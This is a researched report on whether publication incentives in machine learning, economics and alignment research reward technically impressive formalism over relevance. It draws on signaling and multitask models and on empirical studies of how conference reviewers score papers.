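# Publication incentives that reward technically impressive formalism over relevance

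## What does it mean to reward formalism over relevance?

Publication incentives are the jobs, promotions, funding and standing among colleagues that researchers gain by publishing. In several fields that use mathematics, researchers have complained that these rewards go more readily to work that looks technically impressive than to work that helps with the problem at hand. A group of theoretical computer scientists made this complaint about their field's program committees in 2008, and economists and machine learning researchers have made it about their own fields. It also comes up in AI safety research, one branch of which is almost entirely mathematics.

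People use the main terms in this dispute loosely. In this report, formalism means the definitions, equations and proofs that state or support a claim. Relevance means how much a result, if true, helps with the problem that the work gives as its motivation. By this definition, a paper that does little for the problem it opens with is open to criticism, but a number theory paper that promises only number theory is not. Technical difficulty means how much skill and labor a result took, regardless of its usefulness. Difficulty and formalism often occur together, but dense notation can be easy to produce, and a very hard experiment may need no equations.

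### How a conference judges a paper

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences. The best known are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Their procedures are broadly similar.

Authors submit papers anonymously. NeurIPS allows nine pages of main text in 2026, plus appendices where authors can put proofs. Reviewers, many of whom have also submitted papers, "bid" on the submissions they want to read, and the organizers use the bids to assign papers. ICML asks for four reviewers per paper and requires at least three good reviews. Each reviewer writes an assessment and gives scores. The authors then reply, and the reviewers discuss the reply and may change their scores. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a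 batch of submissions, weighs everything and recommends acceptance or rejection, and more senior chairs check the recommendations. At ICML 2026 the process took three months, from the January 28 deadline to the decisions on April 30.

Machine learning conferences receive a very large number of submissions. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four per reviewer. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers, and the organizers removed 779 for breaking rules. Of the 13,763 papers that reached a decision, 5,355 (39%) were accepted. ICLR reports an acceptance rate of 27.4% because it counts every valid submission. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, or about one in four.

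These conferences include relevance in their written review criteria. The ICML review form has separate scores from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation, significance and originality, plus an overall score from 1 to 6. Under significance, reviewers consider whether the paper addresses an important or relevant problem. The form also distinguishes soundness from impact, since a correct and rigorous paper may still contribute little. ICLR tells reviewers to start by asking what specific problem the paper tackles, and its example of a good negative review criticizes a paper for never showing that its problem exists.

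NeurIPS 2026 asks authors to choose a contribution type, and reviewers apply the criteria according to that type. For a theory paper, the primary criterion is correctness, and originality means technical novelty, such as a new proof technique. Significance can come from a new mathematical framework or from progress on a problem that the community already studies. Apart from a remark that a good abstraction should suit the phenomenon it describes, the criteria require reviewers to check very little outside the field. The test is stricter for "Use-Inspired" papers, whose use case must come from people outside the conference and must not be "artificially constructed to present an interesting methodological problem".

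Written criteria are weak evidence of how people review, though. *Want Better ML Reviews?*, a 2026 position paper, argues that reviewer guidelines alone are unlikely to improve reviewing and proposes a system of credits for reviewers instead. On the ICML form, reviewers rate their confidence on a five-point scale, and by choosing any of the three lowest levels they acknowledge that they did not check the mathematics carefully. A proof can therefore count in a paper's favor with a reviewer who has not followed it.

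Reviewer scores don't fully determine which papers are accepted. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, examined 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 and found that the same average score led to different outcomes in different topics. Among papers scoring about 5.0, the average acceptance rate was 52.6% in the five most favored topics and 6.6% in the five least favored. Those are the extremes; in 2026 the median gap between two topics at that score was about six percentage points. Area chairs may have been correcting sensibly for harsh or generous reviewers, and the data don't show whether they were. Either way, some of the judgment isn't recorded on any form. NeurIPS tells area chairs in *Refining the Review Cycle* that their judgment "largely determines our program". Its examples of a critical concern include a possibly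 incorrect proof and a missing baseline (a standard method to compare against), but not a correct theorem that has no bearing on the paper's problem, although the list is only illustrative.

Employers use conference acceptances to judge researchers. *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), written for the Computing Research Association, explains that committees presume a paper is significant if a prestigious conference accepted it, because such conferences review intensely. It calls this shortcut "useful, but not definitive", since strong venues also publish minor papers and good papers appear in weaker venues. It also observes that researchers now publish so much that peers may be unable to read a candidate's work fully and critically, and that counting papers has increased as a result. It recommends resisting this and judging the ideas.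 It lists more consistent recognition by funding bodies among the advantages of journal-style review, which suggests that funders also pay attention to where work appeared.

### Alignment research and its two forums

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Much of it is experimental work on existing models. Agent foundations, the mathematical branch, studies idealized reasoning and decision-making in the hope that the results will help make advanced AI safe. One of its questions is how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, since textbook decision theory places the agent outside that world. A theorem on such a question may be correct and hard to prove while researchers still disagree about whether it is relevant to any AI system that anyone will build.

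Alignment researchers publish at the conferences described above and on two linked websites run by the same team, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a general discussion site where AI is a major topic, and the Alignment Forum is a narrower site for alignment research. According to the forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, the sites share a database, and every Alignment Forum post automatically appears on LessWrong. Alignment Forum members can promote LessWrong posts to the forum, but non-members cannot post there without review.

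Readers on both sites vote on posts and comments, and criticism appears publicly below the post. The votes produce a score called karma, which each site keeps separately. Neither site has conference-style peer review, an annual deadline, a page limit or a panel that must reach a verdict. Readers can also see the author's username, whereas conference reviewers are not supposed to know whose paper they are reading. Forum authors therefore don't have to satisfy a program committee, but they still have an audience to impress, and that audience may have its own preferences about mathematics.

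### Four cases

Complaints about mathematics in papers tend to treat different faults as one. An invented example helps separate them. Suppose a hospital uses software that reads chest X-rays, and its doctors want to know whether the software will stay accurate at a second hospital. Four papers address this question.

One paper includes a proof that the error rate can rise by at most two percentage points. The proof is wrong because it treats the scans as independent of one another, but many of the patients had several scans, and the bound fails without independence.

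Another paper proposes a new way of retraining the software and shows, in trials at five hospitals, that errors fall. It also describes the retraining as an operator on a space of probability distributions and proves that the operator is continuous. The proof is correct, but nothing else in the paper uses it, and the case for the method would be just as strong without it. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) calls such theorems spurious and treats them as one form of "mathiness", the mixing of words and symbols so that the formal part seems to support a claim it does not support.

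The third paper derives the exact number of new scans the software needs in order to adapt, assuming that the hospitals differ only in how common each disease is. The proof runs to forty pages and introduces a new technique. The mathematics is correct and deep, but it doesn't address the doctors' concern, which is that the second hospital has different scanners.

The last paper tests the software on 40 scans from the second hospital, finds no errors and declares it safe. It omits the one line of mathematics it needed. If the software misreads each scan independently with probability p, the chance of 40 correct readings in a row is (1 − p)^40. That chance is still about 5% when p is 7%, or one scan in fourteen, so a test this small cannot comfortably rule out an error rate that high.

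The complaint about incentives is that they reward theorems that add nothing to a paper's argument and deep results that answer a different question from the one at issue. Wrong proofs are a separate problem, since reviewers already have every reason to reject a paper for one if they notice it. Some papers have the opposite fault of leaving out a calculation they need, and a general campaign against equations would make that more common.

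Decoration is easier to spot than a proof that doesn't address the paper's problem. A careful reader can find decoration by imagining the paper without the theorem and checking whether anything else changes. To see that the forty-page proof doesn't address the problem, the reader has to know something about the hospital. This second fault is also more arguable. The same theorem would have been entirely relevant if the paper had been introduced as a study of differences in disease frequency, and some other hospital may need it one day. The fault is in the link between the introduction and the theorem, so a reviewer who checks only the theorem will miss it.

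### Three claims that need different evidence

The statement that the field rewards formalism over relevance combines three claims. People who argue about it often offer evidence for one and draw conclusions about another.

The first claim is that evaluators give formal display more credit than the mathematics earns by supporting the paper's argument. Ideally, one would test this by sending two versions of the same paper, identical except for a decorative theorem, to randomly chosen reviewers. If the plain version did as well or better, that would count against the claim. Counting equations in accepted and rejected papers is a much weaker test, because papers with more mathematics differ in other ways too, and their authors may be stronger researchers. Acceptance rates also vary by topic. Xu and colleagues found that rates at ICLR ranged from 18.3% for papers on recognition to 46.0% for papers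 on radiance fields, a technique for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes. If topics also differ in how much mathematics they use, a raw comparison could make reviewers appear to prefer equations when they don't.

The second claim is that authors respond to the credit. Reviewers might be impressed by theorems even if no author writes one to impress them, so the evidence has to come from what authors add before submission, what they leave out when writing for other readers, and whether they adapt when a conference changes its rules. If the same people wrote equally formal work for outlets with no program committee, training or taste would explain their habits better than incentives would. The contribution types at NeurIPS might offer a test, since applied papers now have their own criteria. A shift in the mix of submissions could mean that authors are responding to the change, although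 they could also be relabeling papers they would have submitted anyway.

The third claim is that this response moves research away from its problem. It is the most serious of the three and the hardest to establish, since it depends on what researchers would otherwise have worked on. A decorative theorem may take its author a week and try readers' patience without changing the underlying research. Research is diverted when an author chooses a question because it will yield a hard proof and passes over one that matters more to the stated problem. Evidence that authors choose the same problems regardless, and add formalism only for review, would count against the claim. So would a good record of apparently irrelevant theorems turning out to be what the original problem needed, though such a record can take decades to build.

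Publication incentives could push a field toward formalism even if no author ever responded to them. Suppose some researchers love hard proofs, others do not, and nobody changes their habits. If committees accept more papers from the first group and employers hire based on acceptances, the first group will gradually fill the field and train its students. Showing that individual authors are sincere would therefore not rule out an effect of incentives; one would also have to look at who got hired and who left.

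## Why would evaluators who want relevance reward difficulty?

ICML and ICLR ask reviewers about relevance on their review forms, and most reviewers presumably try to answer honestly, but they can still end up rewarding difficulty. Economists have studied several situations in which people who want one thing reward another. Three of their models carry over to research papers: one of job applicants, one of employees with several duties, and one of economics journals. The figures for authors and conferences in the examples are invented unless they are attributed to a named work.

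### A theorem as a signal of ability

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers choose among applicants whose productivity they can't observe. In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Education doesn't change the productivity of either group, but getting y units of it requires money, time and effort worth y/2 from the more productive workers and y from the others. Suppose the employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y* units and a wage of 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers skip the education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the more productive workers get it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. The employer then finds that the educated workers are the more productive ones and has no reason to change the rule, even though education didn't make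 them more productive.

The same example works with a theorem in place of education. Reviewers believe that a theorem indicates an able author, and acceptance is worth 10 to any author. Adding a decorative theorem takes time and effort worth 4 to an able author and 12 to a weaker one. The able author gains 6 by including it, while the weaker author would lose 2 and leaves it out. If the conference accepts the papers with theorems, reviewers who later get to know the authors will find their belief confirmed. They have learned who is able but nothing about relevance, because the theorem takes an able author the same time and effort whether or not the paper helps anyone. Spence noted more generally in a footnote that the cost of a signal can fall with one kind of capability and not with another.

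The required difficulty of the theorem is partly arbitrary. If proving it always takes a weaker author three times as much effort as an able one, it separates the two groups whenever the able author's effort is between 3⅓ and 10. A field could settle on 4 or 9, and reviewers would learn the same thing. At 9, though, an able author keeps only 1 of the 10 that acceptance is worth, so even able authors might prefer a lottery. If half the authors are able and the conference has room for half the papers, a random draw gives everyone a chance worth 5 without that effort.

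The signal depends on the gap between the two costs, so authors can keep including theorems after theorems stop signaling ability. Suppose proofs became easy, with a cost of 1 for able authors and 3 for weaker ones. Everyone would include a theorem, since even a half chance of acceptance is worth 5, and theorems would no longer distinguish able authors from weaker ones. But if reviewers took a missing theorem as a sign of weakness, no author could safely leave it out, and reviewers would never see the plain papers that might change their minds. Spence found equilibria of this kind, in which a job prerequisite persists even though it conveys no information. *The More Abstract the Better?*, a later paper on signaling, suggests that online education may cut costs relatively more for less able students, and software that writes proofs might do the same for weaker authors.

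If signaling explains the reward for theorems, reviewers should care less about them when they already know how good the author is. An unknown author's theorem should earn more credit than a famous author's, and theorems should count for more under anonymous review. Notation that anyone can produce should earn little credit. An experiment could test this by showing some reviewers the author's record. If those reviewers gave a decorative theorem as much credit as the others did, they could hardly be using it to judge ability.

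In Spence's model, the employer knows nothing about an applicant except the signal, whereas reviewers can read the whole paper. *Signaling to Experts* extends his model to firms that differ in how well they can assess workers directly, which is closer to a program committee's situation. Reviewers who can judge the work itself need the signal less, so decorative theorems should impress outsiders to a topic more than specialists.

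### Effort goes where reviewers can see it

Evaluators could reward difficulty even if all authors were equally able and everyone knew it, because authors still have to choose what to work on. *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* (Mu, 2025) models journals that can't observe an author's ability or the effort behind a paper. The effort problem is easier to follow on its own.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies employees with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One of its examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. The tests cover basic skills, and opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to teach what the tests measure. The paper also mentions a South Carolina geography teacher who gave students answers to a statewide test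 to improve her performance rating.

Suppose an author has 10 units of effort to divide between difficulty, d, and relevance, r. Reviewers always notice difficulty but recognize relevance only with probability p, so the author's expected reward is d + p·r. For any p below 1, the author does best by putting all the effort into difficulty. Even at p = 0.9, putting it all into relevance would bring an expected reward of 9 instead of 10. If the field values the work at d + 3r, it gets 10 instead of a possible 30.

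This formula may seem biased toward difficulty, since it gives a recognized unit of relevance no more weight than a unit of difficulty. Suppose instead that reviewers share the field's values exactly and reward papers according to d + 3p·r. Authors then switch to relevance once p exceeds one third. Below that point, they still produce no relevance, even though reviewers value it three times as much as difficulty.

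p can be low even when reviewers are careful. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021. When two co-authors each ranked the same pair of joint papers by scientific contribution, they disagreed 32% of the time. Authors' rankings conflicted with the conference's decisions about as often, 34% of the time. Scientific contribution is broader than relevance, but if co-authors often disagree about it, a reviewer with only a few hours will struggle to judge it too.

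Workload may lower p further. *Will anyone review this paper?* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025) models authors who decide where to submit after forming a private view of their paper's quality. When reviewing becomes less accurate, more authors take a chance on elite journals. The extra submissions use up the good reviewers, and accuracy drops again. The model has only one scale of quality, but if tired reviewers get worse at judging relevance sooner than at judging difficulty, the same loop would push authors further towards difficulty.

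Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential and workers can shift effort freely between tasks, the best contract is a fixed wage, with no bonus for the measured task. Their workers enjoy a certain amount of work for its own sake and don't mind how they divide it, so without a bonus they do what the employer asks. If the author in the example would happily do 6 units of work unrewarded, and would spend them on relevance when asked, the field would get 18 instead of 10. A conference can't easily copy this because it has to reject most papers. The nearest equivalent would be a lottery among sound papers.

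The prediction that authors will put no effort into relevance depends on the assumption that the two kinds of effort are perfect substitutes, so that working on a proof neither helps nor hinders work on relevance. But working on a proof sometimes helps. An author trying to bound the error of X-ray software at a second hospital may have to find out how the scanners there differ, and then a reward for difficulty also produces some relevance. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when tasks support each other in this way, the case for rewarding the measurable one gets stronger.

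The example also assumes that the tenth unit of difficulty earns as much as the first. If the reward is instead √d + p·√r, so that each further unit impresses reviewers less, an author facing p = 0.5 puts 8 units into difficulty and 2 into relevance, and the field gets 14. Under the original reward, an author who also cares about the problem, and personally values each unit of relevance at 0.5, will choose relevance whenever p is above 0.5.

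The reward for a paper is also all-or-nothing. In *Towards a Model of Computer Systems Research*, a half-joking analysis of program committees, Anderson describes accepted papers as all counting the same and rejected ones as counting for nothing. If 6 units of difficulty are certain to get a paper accepted, the author can put the other 4 into relevance, although an ambitious author may use them on the next paper. But authors are rarely certain. In *Throwback Thursday*, Raffel argues that acceptance is close to a coin flip for papers in the "messy middle" between the clearly bad and the clearly outstanding. Authors whose papers fall there have reason to keep adding whatever reviewers notice.

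Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend that employers split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the others to someone else. NeurIPS does something similar by judging theory papers and use-inspired papers on separate criteria, though the same author can write both.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms that gives the model some support. The firms tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. This evidence is about how companies organize work, and it doesn't show that researchers neglect relevance.

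A good test of the model for research would be whether authors change what they work on when reviewers get better at seeing relevance. Suppose a conference added practicing doctors to its panels for medical papers for several years. If the doctors changed which papers were accepted, but authors kept starting the same kinds of project, the model would be wrong about how authors respond.

A survey by Rastogi and colleagues counts against the idea that reviewers reward difficulty over relevance. They asked authors with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution and to estimate each one's chance of acceptance. When an author ranked one paper above another and gave them different chances, the two orders agreed 92.6% of the time. Authors who thought reviewers rewarded the wrong thing should have expected their better papers to do worse in more than 7.4% of these comparisons. The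 result isn't decisive, because the survey asked about contribution to the NeurIPS community, and authors may have absorbed that community's tastes. Authors who had already put all their effort into difficulty would also have no relevant paper to compare.

### Standards that drift

Both of these models take the reviewers' standard as given. Ellison (2002), in *Evolving Standards for Academic Publishing*, asked how a standard might change without anyone deciding to change it. Economics papers had roughly doubled in length in 25 years. In the early 1970s, a successful author could expect final acceptance within about nine months. By the time Ellison wrote, it took 20 to 30 months at most top economics journals. In computer science, the average article in the *Journal of the ACM* also grew, from 12 pages in 1975 to 29 in 1999.

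Ellison divides a paper's quality into q, the importance of its main ideas, and r, which covers everything else, including generality, robustness checks, extensions and the discussion of related work. (This r is not the r for relevance in the previous example.) The crucial assumption is that the early work on a paper fixes q, and revision can improve only r.

Journal referees consider a paper publishable if αq + (1 − α)r is at least z, where q is the quality of its ideas, r is its polish, α is the weight given to ideas, and z is the minimum score. Suppose one paper has q = 0.7 and r = 0.2, and another has q = 0.4 and r = 0.6. When α is 0.8, the first scores 0.60 and the second 0.44. When α is 0.4, the first scores 0.40 and the second 0.52, so the more polished paper scores higher despite its weaker idea.

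The model does not determine α. If everyone believes that ideas matter most, authors spend their time on ideas and referees judge papers by their ideas. This standard is stable, but so is one where everyone believes that polish matters most. Referees therefore have to learn their field's standard from the revisions that journals demand of their own papers and from editors' decisions on papers they have refereed.

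If referees set the bar slightly too high, too few papers clear it, and the editor fills the journal by accepting some that the referees considered just short. Papers with strong ideas need only moderate revision and always get in, so the papers near the bar are those with weaker ideas whose authors have revised them as far as they could. The referees correctly conclude that the bar is lower than they thought, but they also wrongly conclude that the journal values the quality added by revision more than they thought, because that would explain why such heavily revised papers got in.

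If referees judged their own work accurately, this would happen only once, because they would lower their standard to the correct level and the editor's decisions would no longer surprise them. Ellison adds the assumption that authors slightly overrate their own submissions, so when a journal asks for revisions, they believe it is holding them to a higher standard than it is. They then apply that imagined standard when they referee other people's papers. The editor again accepts a few papers that the referees thought too weak, the referees shift a little more weight to r, and the cycle repeats. In Ellison's simulation, authors overrate their work by 0.01 on a scale where the best ideas typically score about 0.8, and the weight on ideas falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in about 200 rounds. The drift stops when no idea is good enough to guarantee acceptance, which in this example happens when the weight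 on ideas is about one third.

The bias is evident in machine learning. Rastogi and colleagues told NeurIPS authors that the conference had recently accepted about 21% of submissions, then asked them to estimate their own paper's chance of acceptance. The median estimate was 70%, but the conference accepted 25.8%. Authors invited to review were also too optimistic, though less so. The response rate was only about 27%, and some people may have exaggerated in case reviewers saw their answers. Still, the gap is far wider than Ellison's mechanism requires.

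Anderson describes a similar spiral on program committees. A member whose own paper is rejected concludes that the bar must be higher than the merit they see in that paper, and argues for rejecting more of the others. This explains why the bar rises, but not why the criteria for clearing it change. Ellison explains both.

How much of this applies to formalism depends on whether the mathematics counts as r or q. A more general version of a theorem, or three further propositions in an appendix, is r, and Ellison's model explains why referees might come to expect them. A forty-page proof built on a new technique may be the paper's main idea, which makes it part of q even if it answers the wrong question. The model also fits journals better than conferences, since NeurIPS has no rounds of revision and re-review. Researchers can still add material to a rejected paper before submitting it to the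 next conference.

More r isn't always a loss. Munger, in *Opportunity Cost of Rigor in Econ Publishing*, defends the heavy checking in modern empirical economics as better than a larger number of careless studies. By contrast, SSRC's *Academic Publishing New Rules New Opportunities* gives its writers' impression that reviewers and editors prefer a safe paper with little substance to a bold and interesting one. Ellison doesn't take a side, because his model doesn't cover what readers want.

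Ellison suggests how to test his model. Researchers could check whether referees demand more after journals have demanded more of them, and what happens after an editor who loves revisions steps down. In the model, a temporary push can change the custom permanently, so a quick return to the old standard would count against it. He concedes that small changes to the model can remove the drift, and that other causes, such as more competition or better tools for revising, could have produced the same trends. The long-run increase in r is therefore weak evidence for his mechanism.

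### When difficulty is a fair proxy

Defenders of the present system can accept much of this and still argue that difficulty is a reasonable guide to ability, and that able people tend to do useful work. Spence considered a version of this argument for education, which may help put the right people in the right jobs even if it teaches them nothing. He agreed that one has to compare signaling with the realistic alternatives.

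For a conference, the reply is stronger the more closely ability correlates with relevance. Suppose half the authors are able and there is room for half the papers. If 60% of able authors' papers are relevant and 20% of weaker authors' papers are, a random draw produces a program that is 40% relevant. Accepting only the papers with theorems, which come from the able authors, raises that to 60%, which may well justify the effort the theorems take. If 40% of papers are relevant in both groups, selecting for theorems does no better than a random draw, and each able author has spent 4 units of effort without making the program more relevant.

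Rewarding difficulty can also weaken its connection to relevance. Able authors who spend more effort on harder proofs have less left for relevance, so a figure of 60% from before the practice took hold might fall to 45% afterwards. A field that checked the correlation only once, decades ago, could be relying on it even though it has since weakened.

The case for rewarding difficulty is strongest when the evaluator wants ability itself. A department that hires a mathematician for thirty years can't know which problems will matter by the end, and a record of hard proofs is good evidence that the person can do more of them. A hospital looking for software that works on its scanners has no such reason to reward difficulty. Even the department should require only as much difficulty as it needs to tell candidates apart.

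Reviewers sometimes have better signals of relevance than difficulty. *Honest signaling in academic publishing* (Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues, 2021) uses models of journal submission to show that authors can have reason to be honest about quality when they stand to gain different amounts from good and bad papers. A trial at the second hospital works this way. It costs about the same however good the software is, but only authors whose software copes with the new scanners have a success to report. Where researchers can run such a trial, reviewers have little need to infer relevance from a proof. No such trial is possible for AI systems that nobody has built yet, so reviewers have more reason to fall back on difficulty, but they also cannot check whether the difficult work has been relevant.

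## Do reviewers in fact prefer papers with more mathematics?

Reviewers may have reasons to reward difficulty, but there is little direct evidence on whether they prefer papers with more mathematics. In one randomized experiment, a meaningless equation improved people's opinion of research, except among those trained in mathematics, science or technology. Studies of real machine learning reviews find only a weak link between equations and scores.

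### A meaningless equation

Eriksson (2012) ran the experiment in *The nonsense math effect* after moving from pure mathematics to social science and coming to suspect that some researchers there used equations to look impressive. Eriksson recruited 200 American adults through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All reported a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and each earned $0.50 for about five minutes' work.

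Participants read the abstracts of two well-cited papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about food sharing among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects the chances of getting a job. For each participant, one abstract, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else that the symbols could stand for.

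Eriksson then subtracted each person's rating of the plain abstract from their rating of the one with the equation. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard deviations Eriksson reports.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation (points) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
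| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The equation was assigned to an abstract at random, so the overall gain of 4.7 points is good evidence that the equation itself made the difference. The effect is modest compared with the standard deviation of individual differences, which was 21 points. The group trained in mathematics, science or technology showed no gain, although the data can't rule out one of about three points. The medical group is too small to support any conclusion. Experience of reading research didn't reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

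This pattern fits the idea that people rely on signals when they can't judge the work directly. Eriksson cites a similar experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, who added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological phenomena. Non-experts found these explanations more satisfying, but neuroscientists did not.

Machine learning reviewers most resemble the group that showed no effect, which counts against the complaint. But mathematical training helps a reader recognize nonsense, and the theorems that critics object to are usually correct but unnecessary. Reviewers also see proofs from outside their specialty and may not check them carefully, which the ICML form allows. With such proofs, they may be in much the same position as Eriksson's humanities graduates, although reviewers have the whole paper and more than five minutes.

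### Equation counts at ICLR

Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, collected 28,358 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. They compared equation counts with review scores only for the years with suitable scores: 6,387 papers from 2022 and 2023, when reviewers scored technical and empirical novelty separately, and 8,586 papers from 2025, when reviewers scored each paper's contribution. They made the same comparisons for tables and figures. The numbers below are rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no tendency for the count and the score to rise together.

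| Number of | Technical novelty | Empirical novelty | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.054 |
| Tables | −0.035 | 0.104 | 0.093 |
| Figures | −0.063 | 0.076 | −0.013 |

Neither correlation between equations and novelty is distinguishable from zero. The correlation with contribution is very unlikely to be a fluke in a sample this large, but it is tiny. When squared, it implies that equation counts account for about 0.3% of the variation in how papers rank on contribution. The Pearson correlation is 0.038, which corresponds to 0.14%. For comparison, Jung and colleagues found a slightly larger correlation, 0.050, between submitting a paper early and getting it accepted.

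The equation counts look unreliable. Jung and colleagues extracted them from PDF files with software and capped each count at ten to limit errors. The sample sizes suggest that they applied the cap by excluding papers with counts above ten. Of 8,624 papers with contribution scores, 8,586 remain in the equation analysis but only 7,192 in the table analysis. If that is how the cap worked, the software found more than ten equations in just 38 papers. That is hard to believe at a conference where a single theory paper can have dozens, so the software probably missed most equations.

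Random counting errors pull a correlation towards zero, so the true correlation may be stronger than reported. If only a quarter of the variation in the recorded counts reflected real differences between papers, the true correlation with contribution would be about 0.11, which is twice the reported figure but still small. If the cap removed the most mathematical papers, though, the analysis also provides little evidence about them.

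An average over all of ICLR could also hide a strong preference in one part of it. Suppose equations made no difference to the contribution scores of nine papers in ten, but had a correlation of 0.5 with the scores of the other tenth, the theory papers. If the two groups had similar averages and spreads, the overall correlation would be about 0.05, close to what Jung and colleagues found. They don't report results by topic, so we can't tell whether the preference is faint everywhere or strong among theorists.

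The data also can't show that the equations caused the higher scores, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. They still advise researchers whose papers score low to write concisely "with tables/equations". They also write that equations help with novelty, but their own figures don't support this. Researchers who take the advice will add equations whether or not reviewers care about them.

### Theorems as predictors of acceptance

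Before the ICLR study, Kang, Ammar and colleagues had trained simple programs to predict which papers a conference would accept, in *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (2018). The programs used features such as the length of the title, the words in the abstract, and the number of theorems and equations. For ICLR 2017, the best program was right 65.3% of the time, while a program that rejected everything would have been right 57.6% of the time. Kang and colleagues then removed one feature at a time. Accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points without the theorem count and by the same amount without the equation count. The largest drop, 5.4 points, came from leaving out whether the paper had an appendix.

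These drops are weak evidence that theorems help, because the test was very small. Kang and colleagues describe setting aside 5% of each group of papers for testing, which for ICLR would be about 21 papers. Classifying one paper differently would then change the accuracy by almost five points, more than the whole effect of the theorem count. This kind of test also shows only that a feature is useful for prediction, not whether theorems make acceptance more or less likely.

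In their larger sample of 11,778 preprints, removing the theorem count lowered the accuracy from 79.1% to 78.1%, and the equation count wasn't among the six most useful features. Kang and colleagues didn't have actual rejections for these papers, so they labeled a preprint "probably-rejected" if its authors had posted it around a conference deadline and it didn't later appear at any of nine leading venues. Some of those papers may never have been submitted. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell from their method whether a useful feature marks strong papers or biases reviewers.

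If reviewers generally favored theorems, the more mathematical research areas should do better. In *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017) found no observable bias towards any research area among the papers accepted at NIPS (now NeurIPS). This is mild evidence against a general preference for mathematics, but it doesn't rule out a preference for theorems within each area. Xu and colleagues also later found large differences between topics at ICLR.

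### How much relevance counts

Reviewers could neglect relevance without particularly liking theorems, so we also need evidence of what drives their overall verdicts. Kang and colleagues examined 275 reviews of 137 papers from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main conference on language technology, and calculated how closely the score for each criterion matched the overall recommendation.

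| Criterion | Correlation with overall recommendation |
|---|---|
| Substance | 0.59 |
| Clarity | 0.42 |
| Appropriateness for the conference | 0.30 |
| Impact | 0.16 |
| Comparison with earlier work | 0.15 |
| Originality | 0.08 |
| Soundness | 0.01 |

Substance here refers mainly to the amount of work in a paper, not its quality. Its top ranking fits both the model in which authors put their effort where reviewers can see it and Ellison's account of how referees come to value what authors can add to a paper. A decorative theorem adds to the visible amount of work, but so does another experiment. The figure for soundness is hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers value rigor for its own sake.

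Impact is the closest of these criteria to relevance, and it is only weakly linked to the verdict. This is partly because reviewers gave most papers similar impact scores, so those scores can't explain much of the difference in verdicts. Their standard deviation was 0.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for substance. Reviewers may not care about impact, or they may not be able to tell which papers will have it.

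The sample is also small and unrepresentative, because authors and reviewers had to volunteer their papers and reviews. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in more recent ICLR data, where overall ratings in 2024 and 2025 followed contribution scores most closely, then soundness scores. The ACL figures shouldn't be read as a general ranking of what reviewers value.

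Reviewers also differ in how they turn the same criteria into a verdict. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, studied this with 9,197 reviews from the 2017 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). They looked for the single rule for turning criteria scores into recommendations that came closest to the recommendations reviewers gave. They required only that a paper scoring at least as high as another on every criterion never get a lower recommendation.

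They measured closeness by adding up the absolute differences between the rule's recommendations and the reviewers'. They proved that, within a broad family of measures, this is the only one that meets three conditions. If all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, the rule must give it that recommendation too. If one paper's recommendations are at least as good as another's when both sets are sorted, the rule can't place it lower. And no reviewer can bring the rule's recommendations closer to their own views by misreporting them. In the simplest case, where everyone reviews every paper and gives it the same criteria scores, the rule yields the median recommendation.

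When Noothigattu and colleagues used this rule to choose as many papers as IJCAI had accepted, 79.2% of their choices matched the conference's. Not all of the mismatch comes from how individual reviewers weigh the criteria, because the real decisions also involved discussion. Still, weighting could easily decide whether a paper with strong proofs but little practical use is accepted.

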